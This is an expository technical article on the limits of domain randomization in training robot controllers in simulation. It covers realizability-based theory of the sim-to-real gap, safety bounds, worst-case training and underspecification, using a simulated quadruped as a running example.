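# Limits of domain randomization against unmodeled factors and unknown unknowns

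## What domain randomization varies and what it leaves out

Domain randomization is a method of training robot controllers in computer simulation while randomly varying the simulator's settings. One practice run might have a heavier robot, another a slipperier floor, and another a lag in the motors. Engineers look for a single controller that copes with all of these variations, expecting that it will also cope with the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists four-legged walking, dexterous robot hands and champion-level drone racing among the results that the method helped to produce. It is harder to say how well the method protects a robot against factors that nobody thought to vary.

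The controller is usually called a *policy*. It is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes in observations (joint angles, body tilt, perhaps a camera image) and outputs actions (motor commands). In reinforcement learning, the network begins by acting more or less at random and receives a numerical reward for doing what its designers want. An algorithm then adjusts its weights so that rewarded behavior becomes more common. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) says this usually takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could mean thousands of hours on a physical machine that random exploration may well damage. A simulator avoids both problems. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) taught the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, to walk by running 4,096 simulated environments at once on one graphics card.

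No simulator is exact. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) trace the mismatch between simulation and reality, known as the reality gap, to omitted physical phenomena, wrong estimates of the quantities that the simulator does include, and the error from advancing time in small steps. Learning can make the problem worse, since a policy may come to depend on any quirk of the simulator that raises the reward. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, a difference between two environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well one policy does in each. Nobody can remove the reality gap entirely, but a policy can still work if it tolerates what remains, and domain randomization is an attempt to produce that tolerance.

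### The training objective

The quadruped will serve as a running example. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* sampled the foot's friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.1 and varied body mass and other quantities by 5 to 20 percent of their starting values. The friction coefficient is the largest sideways force a foot can resist divided by the force pressing it down, so a low value means a slippery floor. Suppose a 12-kilogram robot is simulated with a mass from 9.6 to 14.4 kilograms and friction from 0.4 to 1.1. These two intervals are its randomization ranges.

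At the start of each practice run, or episode, the simulator draws one mass and one friction value and holds them until the episode ends. The robot walks or falls over, the program adds up the reward, and after a batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts the weights and draws new values. In roughly the notation of Muratore and colleagues, training searches for the weights that maximize

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta,\,\xi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

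The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\xi$ is the list of simulator parameters, in the example one mass and one friction value. The distribution $p(\xi)$ gives the probability of each list, and designers most often make it uniform over the ranges. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ in one episode of $T$ steps. Its probability depends on $\xi$ as well as on the policy, because the same command moves a heavy robot differently from a light one. The reward at step $t$ is $r(s_t,a_t)$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The inner average is the expected return over trajectories in one simulated world, and the outer average is over worlds. Without the outer average, this is ordinary reinforcement learning in a single simulator.

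The real robot appears nowhere in the expression. It has an influence only through $p(\xi)$, which somebody has to choose.

Most projects vary far more than two quantities. For its maze-exploring legged robots, *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) randomizes the trunk's mass and center of mass, foot size, joint damping and friction, gravity, the grip and softness of the ground, motor strength, and the delay before a command takes effect. It also adds noise to the sensor readings, delays the terrain measurements by up to 60 milliseconds, and pushes the robot at up to 0.3 meters per second. For policies that use cameras, Muratore and colleagues add colors, lighting, camera position and glare to the usual list. Some schemes widen the ranges automatically as the policy improves, but a person still chooses which quantities to vary.

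### The hope that reality would be one more variation

The hope behind domain randomization is usually stated in the words of Tobin and colleagues: with enough variability in the simulator, "the real world may appear to the model as ...". They tested this only for vision, training a network to locate simple geometric objects on a table from rendered images alone. They varied the lighting, the camera position, the number of distracting objects and all the textures from image to image. The textures were plain colors, gradients and checkerboards, with no attempt at realism. On 480 real webcam photographs, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimeters, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters on simulated images. Real images were therefore still harder for the network than simulated ones, but the detector was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp in clutter.

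Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, extended domain randomization to physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target, and they randomized 95 parameters in the simulation. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its default, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and puck friction from 0.1 to 5. They did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same target motion. A policy with memory, which can infer from recent experience how the arm and puck respond, still succeeded in 89 percent of 28 real trials. A network without memory succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials, and a memoryless network trained without randomization failed all 10 of its trials.

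They then retrained the policy several times, each time with one item on the list held fixed or switched off. Real-world success fell to 64 percent with fixed arm masses, 48 percent with fixed puck friction, 29 percent with a fixed interval between actions, and 25 percent without simulated sensor noise. Each condition had only 12 to 27 trials, so the exact order means little. But the drops are large, and the two largest came from timing and sensor noise, which are not obvious things to vary in a puck-pushing task. A designer who had randomized only the obvious physical quantities would have got a policy that did much worse on the real robot.

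The argument in both papers is about the amount of variation, which leaves open whether the variation has to be of the right kind. Muratore and colleagues credit Jakobi, who added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators in the 1990s, with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Jakobi hypothesized in 1997 that it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete a simulation is, as long as the controller performs reliably in it. This has some support for images, since checkerboard patterns unlike anything in a real room helped Tobin's network. Random textures have no obvious equivalent in physics. Muratore and colleagues knew of no research suggesting that physically implausible dynamics, such as negative masses, are useful, and changing the parameters of a rigid-body simulator does not make it simulate anything other than rigid bodies.

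The method has worked despite these limits. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), legged robots now routinely walk using policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomized dynamics and learned models of the motors, and need no further training on the real machine. Manipulation is harder and typically requires some real data. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) cautions students that randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the variations in training, but does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions.

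### Five ways the real world can differ from training

"Within or near" covers several different situations. Suppose again that the quadruped trained with masses from 9.6 to 14.4 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.1.

| Case | Example | Relation to the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| In-range value | Mass 13 kg, friction 0.6 | Training included many worlds like this |
| Unusual combination | Mass 14.3 kg and friction 0.41 together | Each value is in range, but the pair seldom or never came up |
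| Out-of-range value | Oil on the floor, friction 0.1 | The simulator could produce it, but training never did |
| Look-alike mechanism | A draining battery weakens the motors | The simulator has no battery, but a heavier robot moves in much the same way |
| Novel mechanism | A cracked leg bends and springs back | The simulator has no such effect, and no mass or friction value imitates it |

Domain randomization is meant to handle real-world values that fall within the randomized range, but *Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it. Theorists use the term "realizability" for the assumption that reality is one of the simulated worlds. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes this as the aim of domain randomization, which tries to get the real world to fall within the training support.

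Unusual combinations of parameter values matter more when there are many parameters. If each of the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomized is split into a low half and a high half, there are $2^{95}$ combinations, or about $4\times10^{28}$. Their training used about 100 million simulated steps in episodes of 100 steps, which gives roughly a million draws. The policy therefore never encountered nearly all of the combinations and has to interpolate. Designers could use the draws better by linking parameters that go together in reality, such as a floor's look and its grip. This would also reduce implausible combinations, which Lee warns can teach the wrong lessons. But linking can exclude combinations that do occur. If the designer of the quadruped assumes that heavy robots have grippy feet, a heavy robot with worn feet lies outside training, even though both of its values are in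 range.

A value outside the training range at least has a clear remedy, which is to widen the range and train again. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) study such cases in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, including a two-legged robot on an oiled surface or with a load of up to 80 percent of its own weight. A quantity that the designer holds fixed also belongs in this category, because its range has zero width.

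People tend to conflate the last two rows. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that motor torque scales with battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age, yet simulators rarely include a battery. A policy trained on heavy bodies may still handle the loss of torque, because weak motors on a normal body produce similar motion to normal motors on a heavy one. This ambiguity happens to help robustness, but *Physical AI* mentions it as a nuisance for engineers trying to measure a robot's parameters, because different mixes of motor strength, payload and controller gain can produce nearly identical trajectories.

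In their best-known test, Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips to the underside of the puck. This lowered the puck's friction and changed the contact in ways that the simulator did not represent, but the policy still succeeded 91 percent of the time. Much of the packet's effect was on friction, which had varied fifty-fold in training. The result is therefore good evidence that the policy can handle unmodeled mechanisms whose effects resemble those of the varied parameters, but much weaker evidence that it can handle novel ones.

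A measure that Aljalbout and colleagues use for the reality gap makes the boundary more exact. Let $T_\xi(\cdot\mid s,a)$ be the simulator's distribution over the next state, given state $s$ and action $a$, and let $T_{\text{real}}$ be the real one. Let $D$ measure how far apart two distributions are, and let $\Xi$ be the set of parameter lists that training can draw. Then take the best match that any of them offers:

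$$d(\Xi)=\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[D\big(T_\xi(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. For an in-range value $d$ is zero. For an out-of-range value it is positive but falls to zero once the designer widens $\Xi$ far enough. For a missing mechanism it generally stays above zero however wide the ranges become; a look-alike leaves it small and a novel mechanism leaves it large. There is no sharp line between small and large, and the same mechanism can sit on either side. At a steady walk, a weak battery is much like extra weight. In a series of jumps the torque sags and recovers with each burst of effort, and no constant mass does that. Nor does a small $d$ settle how well the robot will perform, since one slightly wrong step leads to a state where the next step may be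 worse.

The first three rows of the table involve parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in equations that are otherwise right. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the equations themselves. According to *Physical AI*, no parameter value can correct a model that omits the twisting of a cable or the give in a rubber gripper pad. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that collecting more data does not help when the model cannot represent the effect. The Go1 project had this problem with its motor model. Its first policies had significant trouble on the real robot until the team recorded joint data from the hardware and trained a small network to predict the torque the motors actually deliver.

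### Average and worst cases

Even inside its ranges, domain randomization maximizes an average, and a good average can hide a bad corner. Imagine a bold gait that scores 100 on most floors but falls and scores 0 on the slipperiest 5 percent, and a cautious gait that scores 80 everywhere. The bold gait averages 95, so the training objective prefers it. A designer who worries about falls would prefer the alternative known as worst-case or minimax training,

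$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;J(\theta,\xi)$$

where $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the expected return in the single world $\xi$. This picks the cautious gait, 80 against 0. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, make the general point that a policy which does well on average across simulated domains is not necessarily robust, because it may give up performance on some parameters to gain it on others. They also describe a compromise in which training concentrates on the worst-performing fraction of the draws. In practice the minimum often comes from a second network that learns to disturb the first. Any bound obtained this way holds for the disturbances that the designer allowed. Worst-case training changes how a policy treats the worlds in $\Xi$, and adds none to them.

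### Unmodeled is not the same as unknown

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) divides an AI system's uncertainty into known unknowns, the uncertain aspects of the world for which the system has a model, and unknown unknowns, which it equates with the unmodeled aspects. That is reasonable if we consider only the system itself, because the quadruped's policy has the same weights whether its designers forgot about batteries or decided to leave them out.

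Designers can know about a factor and still leave it out of a simulator. Tobin and colleagues named flexing parts, play in the gears, wear and fluid dynamics as effects that the simulators of 2017 did not capture. They also deliberately fixed the height of the simulated table, because their system had to estimate positions from a single uncalibrated camera. Simulator builders usually leave out batteries because their behavior is hard to model. Some omissions are unavoidable. Dietterich recalls an old puzzle in AI, that nobody can list every condition for a car to start, since the list would have to include the absence of a potato in the tail pipe. A complete model would also not be worth building, because more complex models need more data to learn their parameters.

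Designers can address an omission they know about. For example, they can test a robot on a low battery, forbid jumping below a certain charge, or fit a voltage alarm. They can't take such targeted measures against an unknown unknown, a factor they did not know to consider. Unknown unknowns are also hard to study, because a researcher who oils a floor or tapes a packet of chips to a puck has already thought of that factor, even if it is new to the policy. Such experiments can only stand in for real surprises, and they do so better when the test conditions are chosen by people who did not choose the randomization ranges.

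Some kinds of evidence come closer than others to testing domain randomization against unknown unknowns. A theorem can establish what follows from its assumptions, but not that a particular robot satisfies them. A controlled simulation can test the effect of one missing factor thousands of times, but only if a programmer can specify that factor. Trials on real robots include all the physics, known or not, but cover few conditions, usually with few repetitions. An automated search for failures can find combinations of conditions that nobody expected, within the limits of the simulator. Tests of runtime monitors, which check during operation whether conditions are still manageable, can measure missed and false alarms on the anomalies that testers supply. A driverless fleet's record comes closest to sampling unknown unknowns as they occur, though only on the roads where the fleet drives. Because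 the record reflects the whole system, it can rarely show how much of the result is due to randomized training.

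## What can be proved when the real world is among the simulated ones

Most theorems about domain randomization assume the favorable case, in which some setting of the simulator reproduces reality exactly. For this case, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, analyzed how much reward a policy trained only in simulation loses in the real world. The loss ranges from almost none of the reward to almost all of it, depending on the conditions.

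### A set of worlds with the real one inside

Chen and colleagues treat the simulator as a set $\mathcal{U}$ of Markov decision processes, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state and depend only on the current state and action. All the processes in $\mathcal{U}$ share their states, actions, rewards, starting state and number of steps $H$ (the horizon), but they differ in their transition probabilities. For the quadruped, each pair of a mass and a friction coefficient gives one such process, or "world".

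The simulator draws one world $w$ per episode and does not reveal which one it is. Let $V_w^\pi$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ expects to earn in world $w$. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best average,

$$\pi_{\text{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\nu}\big[V_w^{\pi}\big]$$

where $\nu$ is the uniform distribution over $\mathcal{U}$. This is an idealization, since nobody can promise that a neural network will reach the optimum, and a network that falls short may do worse than the theorems allow. The maximum is over history-dependent policies, whose actions can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

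Let $w^*$ be the real world and $V^*_{w^*}$ the reward of the best possible policy for it. The sim-to-real gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{w^*}-V^{\pi}_{w^*}$$

Both terms refer to the real world, unlike in the performance gap of the previous section. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the gap is at most $H$. If the gap grows in proportion to $H$, the policy loses a fixed share of the reward however long it runs. If the gap grows more slowly, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer.

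All of these results assume that $w^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}$. This assumption, called realizability, is strong because a single setting of the simulator must give the right probability for every next state, from every state and under every action. In the previous section's notation, $d(\Xi)$ must be exactly zero. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that engineers normally build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it before randomizing. Calibration reduces parametric uncertainty, but it can't add a factor that the simulator doesn't model, such as a battery.

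### Bounds for finitely many worlds

Suppose $\mathcal{U}$ contains $M$ worlds. Chen and colleagues also assume that in each world, the robot can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average if it takes the fastest route. $D$ is called the diameter.

The easiest case is one where the worlds are distinguishable. For any two of them there is some state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by at least $\delta$ in total. Then

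$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})=O\!\left(\frac{D\,M^{3}\,\log(MH)\,\log^{2}(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^{4}}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. The horizon appears only inside logarithms, so the bound is polylogarithmic in $H$: lengthening the episode a thousandfold raises it only modestly. The robot loses some reward early on, while it works out which world it is in, and very little afterwards. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tightened the analysis so that the bound grows with the logarithm of $H$ instead of its cube. Similar worlds are costly, though. Halving $\delta$ raises the $1/\delta^4$ factor sixteenfold.

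When worlds can be arbitrarily similar, the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\right)$$

Ignoring the logarithm, this bound grows with the square root of the episode length $H$, so an episode four times as long doubles the bound on the total loss and halves the bound on the loss per step.

No method can do much better than a gap that grows with the square root of $H$. Chen and colleagues prove that for any history-dependent policy, however it was obtained, there is a set of $M$ worlds, one of them the real world, for which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$, provided $M$, $D$ and $H$ are large enough. The simplest hard case resembles a row of $M$ slot machines, one of which pays slightly better than the rest. If its advantage is about $\sqrt{M/H}$, finding it takes a large part of the episode, and by then the policy has lost about $\sqrt{MH}$.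 The upper and lower bounds grow with $H$ at nearly the same rate, but they differ by a factor of about $M\sqrt{D}$, so the theory doesn't settle how much harm a large number of worlds does.

These results describe how the loss grows, but they are far too loose to certify a particular robot. With 100 worlds, a diameter of 10 steps and a hidden constant of 1, the square-root bound drops below $H$, the most any policy could lose, only after about 2.6 billion steps. At 50 actions per second, that is 20 months without a reset. By comparison, episodes in the puck-pushing experiment of Peng and colleagues lasted 100 steps.

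### Why the policy needs memory

A small example shows why the policy has to be history-dependent. Suppose a machine has two positions, one of which earns a reward of 1 per step, and two commands. In the first world, command A always leads to the rewarded position and command B to the other one. In the second world, the wires are swapped, so the commands do the opposite. The machine's position doesn't reveal the wiring, so a policy without memory has to treat both worlds alike. In at least one of them it will earn no more than about half of the possible reward, which leaves a gap of about $H/2$ or more. A policy with memory can try command A, see where the machine ends up, and choose correctly from then on, so it loses at most one step's reward in either world.

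The policy needs randomization to train on the swapped wiring at all, and memory to tell which of the two arrangements it faces. This is consistent with the puck-pushing trials of Peng and colleagues, where the policy with memory did better, although the samples were small.

### Comparing the trained policy with one that identifies its world

It is hard to prove anything about $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ directly, because all we know about it is that its average reward is the highest possible. Chen and colleagues get around this by designing a second policy whose behavior they can analyze. Suppose this comparison policy loses at most $C$ in every one of the $M$ worlds. Its average loss is then at most $C$. The trained policy has the best average, so its average loss is at most $C$ too. No loss is negative, so even if the whole of it fell on a single world, the loss there would be at most $M\times C$.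 The real world is one of the $M$, and hence

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})\le M\,C$$

The bound includes the factor $M$ because training optimizes only the average over worlds. With 100 worlds and $C=5$, the trained policy could lose 500 in the real world and nothing anywhere else, and its average would still be as good as the comparison policy's. The last step of the argument uses realizability, because if the real world is not in the set, the average contains no term for it and the argument gives no bound.

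For distinguishable worlds, the comparison policy works by elimination. It picks two candidate worlds, finds the state and action where their predictions differ most, goes to that state, and tries the action repeatedly. It then discards the world under which the observations are less likely. After $M-1$ rounds, one candidate remains, and the policy acts optimally for that world until the episode ends. Each round needs $n_0$ trials, and getting into position for each trial takes on the order of $MD$ steps, because the policy does not yet know which world's directions to follow. The total is about $D M^2 n_0$ steps, and the averaging argument multiplies this by another factor of $M$, giving $D M^3 n_0$.

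Elimination fails when worlds are nearly identical, because no reasonable number of trials will separate them. The comparison policy for this case is optimistic. It acts as if it were in whichever remaining world offers the highest long-run reward until the observed transitions stray too far from that world's predictions, then drops that world and moves to the next most promising one. If the chosen world is wrong but its predictions hold up, little reward is lost, because the policy earns about as much as it would in that world. If the predictions fail, the policy soon drops the world. The loss is of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and multiplying by $M$ gives the bound stated earlier.

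These results show that there are strategies that identify the world by elimination or by optimism, so the policy with the best average performance can't be much worse than those strategies. The results don't show that a trained network uses either one.

### Irreversible mistakes

The guarantee fails without the assumption about the diameter. Chen and colleagues show this with a set of worlds in which the robot starts in front of $M$ doors. In each world, one door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the others lead to rooms that give no reward. The robot cannot leave a room after entering it. The doors look the same in every world, so the policy can only guess. It guesses wrong with probability $1-1/M$ and then misses nearly all the available reward. The gap grows in proportion to $H$, even though the real world is in the set and the policy has memory.

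Chen and colleagues point out that bounded diameter is realistic for many robot tasks, since a mechanical arm can move from one position to another in limited time. The assumption is less realistic for the failures people worry about most. A quadruped that breaks a leg, or a drone that hits a wall, can't return to its earlier state. If the model includes such states, the diameter is infinite and the bounds do not apply. Memory also can't help a policy avoid a crash if the crash is its first informative observation.

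### Infinitely many worlds and the width of the ranges

Friction and mass vary continuously, so a real simulator contains infinitely many worlds and the chance of drawing exactly the right one is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore ask how often training draws a world close to the real one. They need a way to measure the distance between worlds, and they assume that near $w^*$ the trained policy's reward changes by at most $L$ times that distance. This is their smoothness condition. Let $\mathcal{C}_\epsilon$ be the set of simulated worlds within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, and $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ the probability of drawing one of them. For small enough $\epsilon$,

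$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\log(H\,\mathcal{N})}}{\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)}+L\,\epsilon\right)$$

The eluder dimension $d_e$ and a covering number $\mathcal{N}$ replace the count of worlds. Roughly, $d_e$ measures how many observations can still be surprising before the data identify a world, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of representative worlds needed to approximate all the others. Division by $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ replaces the earlier multiplication by $M$. A larger tolerance $\epsilon$ makes it more likely that a drawn world counts as close to the real one, but it also increases the last term.

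Suppose the quadruped's designer randomizes mass, friction and motor delay, each uniformly and independently. A simulated world is close if each parameter falls within a window around its true value that is one tenth as wide as its range. The probability of drawing a close world is $0.1^3=0.001$. If the designer doubles all three ranges, the windows stay the same size because the physics has not changed. Each window then covers one twentieth of its range, and the probability falls to $0.05^3=0.000125$. With all else fixed, the first term of the bound grows eightfold. Doubling ten ranges would multiply it by 1,024.

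The calculation assumes that the true values lie well inside the ranges. If all three lie exactly at the edge, half of each window falls outside, and the probability is 0.000125 before any widening. After the doubling, the windows fit completely inside the new ranges and the probability is still 0.000125, so widening does not change this term for this robot. If the true values were far outside the original ranges, the widening would raise the probability from zero to a positive value and provide a bound where there was none before.

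A weaker upper bound raises the limit on how large the gap could be, but the actual gap may stay the same, so the bound does not prove that performance gets worse. "All else fixed" is also a simplification, because widening the ranges can change $D$, $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ as well. Experiments are needed to find out whether wide ranges make robots perform worse.

Still, some dependence on close draws is unavoidable, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. It has $4H+5$ worlds and two actions, the first of which always earns 1/2. The second earns 1 in one exceptional world and less than 1/4 in all the others. Trying the second action once loses more than 1/4 in each of the $4H+4$ ordinary worlds, or more than $H+1$ in total, and can gain at most $H/2$ in the exceptional world. A policy that maximizes the average therefore never tries it. If the exceptional world is the real one, the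 policy loses 1/2 at every step, and the gap is again proportional to $H$. The policy fails even though it has memory, can recover from mistakes, and has the real world in its training set, because no other simulated world resembles the real one.

### Later theory and the realizability assumption

Theorists have since extended these results to more realistic settings, mostly still assuming realizability. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) studies continuous systems that the controller observes only partly. It models both the simulator and reality as linear systems and shows that a policy from a form of worst-case training can compete with the optimal real-world policy.

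Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyzed a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the controller must keep a quadratic cost low. The designer runs $N$ experiments on the real system, estimates its parameters, and randomizes over a region around the estimate that probably contains the true values. The extra cost compared with the ideal controller then shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, which is the best possible rate. One term in their general bound grows with the variance of the sampling distribution, so they shrink the region as data come in.

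Averaging is less risky here than it was for the bold gait of the previous section, because a controller that fails to stabilize any noticeable share of the sampled systems has an infinite average cost. Fujinami and colleagues give an example in which the state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step without control. A controller designed for an estimated factor of 1.01 only reduces the growth factor to about 1.008, so the system still diverges. Yet a single controller can stabilize every system of this kind with a factor between 0.3 and 1.8. The proof for domain randomization doesn't capture this tolerance, since its formula limits the width of the sampling region to about $2\times10^{-13}$ in this example. In simulations of a slightly larger system, domain randomization stabilized the system with fewer experiments than designing for the estimate alone, but Fujinami and colleagues could not prove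 this advantage.

They assume realizability and leave model misspecification, where no parameter value is right, to future work. They also call robustness to misspecification a key explanation for the method's success in robotics. If they are right, this theory does not yet cover the property that matters most in practice. Their follow-up addresses a different assumption, that training finds the optimum. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025), Fujinami, Lee and colleagues prove that a common training algorithm reaches the best controller for a finite sample of linear systems, if the sampled systems are not too different.

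Fickinger and colleagues study offline domain randomization, which fits the distribution over simulator parameters to recorded data from the real system before training begins. They prove that with enough data, the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameters. This result requires both realizability and data that distinguish the true parameters from other values. Otherwise, the fit approaches a set of parameter values that the data cannot distinguish. For example, recordings of a quadruped walking steadily might not show whether its body is heavy or its motors are weak.

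In an appendix, they drop realizability and obtain a bound with a penalty for misfit. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real probabilities of the next state and those of the fitted model. (The measure is total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1.) Their theorem puts the penalty at $4H^2\Delta$, though their proof supports the smaller value

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{model}}(\pi)+2H^{2}\Delta$$

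This relaxes the assumption but is still very demanding. The gap cannot exceed $H$, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below $1/(2H)$. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the model must be off by less than 0.0005 in total variation at every state and action. Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a nearly noiseless robot lands a millimeter from where the model predicts, $\Delta$ can be close to 1.

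A more forgiving distance appears in the work of As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, who are concerned with safety. They add up a cost for unsafe events, such as collisions, and want to keep the real total $C_{\text{real}}$ under a limit. The real dynamics need not match any simulated world. They prove that

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[W(T_\xi,T_{\text{real}})\big]$$

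Here $C_\xi$ is the cost in the simulated world with parameters $\xi$, and $L_C$ measures how sharply the future cost can change with the state. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones, so a millimeter of error counts as a millimeter. Small errors still add up, since the fraction in front equals $99L_C$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

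Nobody can compute $W$ without data from the real system, so As and colleagues replace it with a penalty, which is a constant times the difference between randomized simulators' predictions of the next state. They train the policy to avoid situations where this difference is large. Their safety theorem holds if the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch, which is plausible when the predictions differ because of a parameter such as friction. But if none of the simulators includes a battery, they can all predict the same outcome for a jump that the real robot has no power to make. The penalty is then close to zero even though the error is large.

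Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, remove the dependence on the simulator altogether, at the price of real data. They suppose that a safe policy is already running on the real system and that a simulator has produced a candidate to replace it. Before the candidate acts, they estimate its real cost from the old policy's recorded runs. Each cost in a recorded run gets a weight,

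$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

which says how much more likely the new policy would have been to take the actions up to that point. The real world's transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out, so neither the designer nor the simulator has to know them. The candidate goes into service only if a statistical upper bound on its cost is below the limit. By dividing a fixed allowance for error among successive tests, Tangri and Calliess keep the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy below a chosen level, however many updates follow. A poor simulator makes the procedure need more data but does not weaken the guarantee.

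The method can only approve candidates that behave much like the old policy. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the run's weight is about 13,800, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. The proof assumes that the weights have a known maximum and that the candidate will work in the same environment where the runs were recorded. The guarantee no longer applies if that environment changes, for example if somebody oils the floor after the test.

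## Why covering the training variation guarantees nothing outside it

The guarantees in the previous section hold only if the real world is one of the simulated worlds, is close to one, or has supplied recordings from the real system. If none of these conditions holds, no amount of variation in the simulator can guarantee how the robot will behave. Two small constructions prove this, one about policies and one about worlds.

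### Two policies with the same training return

Suppose the simulator holds some factor $z$ at 0. For the quadruped, $z$ could be springiness, because its simulated legs and floors are perfectly rigid whatever the mass and friction. Let $\pi_A$ be a policy that walks well in simulation. Let $\pi_B$ be a policy that acts exactly like $\pi_A$ after every sequence of observations that can occur with $z=0$, and cuts power to the motors after any other sequence. If $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in world $\xi$, then

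$$J(\pi_A,\xi)=J(\pi_B,\xi)\quad\text{for every simulated world }\xi$$

The two policies have the same average over worlds and the same minimum, so worst-case training doesn't separate them either. Drawing a billion worlds instead of a thousand doesn't help, and neither does a final test on held-out simulated worlds. If the real leg flexes, so that $z=1$, the knee sensor records a wobble that no rigid leg produces, and from then on $\pi_A$ may keep walking while $\pi_B$ collapses.

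Simulated sensor noise weakens the construction slightly, because enough noise gives almost any sequence of readings a tiny probability. Suppose the readings that separate the policies appear in one simulated episode in a billion. The policies' average returns then differ by at most a billionth of the largest possible return, and a training run of a million episodes has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such an episode.

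No engineer would write $\pi_B$ on purpose, but experiments show that ordinary training produces models that differ in this hidden way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices. On ordinary test photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones. The standard deviation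 was only 0.3 points when the brightness was changed, so some shifts expose much less disagreement than others.

Another of their tests, closer to domain randomization, showed that training on several types of camera did not determine how models would perform on a new one. Ten models, differing only in some of their starting weights, learned to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from four camera types. Their scores varied more on a fifth type, missing from the training data, than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues also checked how closely the probabilities given by two of the models matched the true rate of disease. The two models did nearly equally well on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the fifth.

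D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward a wrong pattern. In those cases, identically trained models should all fail in the same way, whereas underspecified models fail differently from one another. Retraining with new seeds is therefore a useful way for a robotics team to detect underspecification, but copies that agree with one another can still all be wrong.

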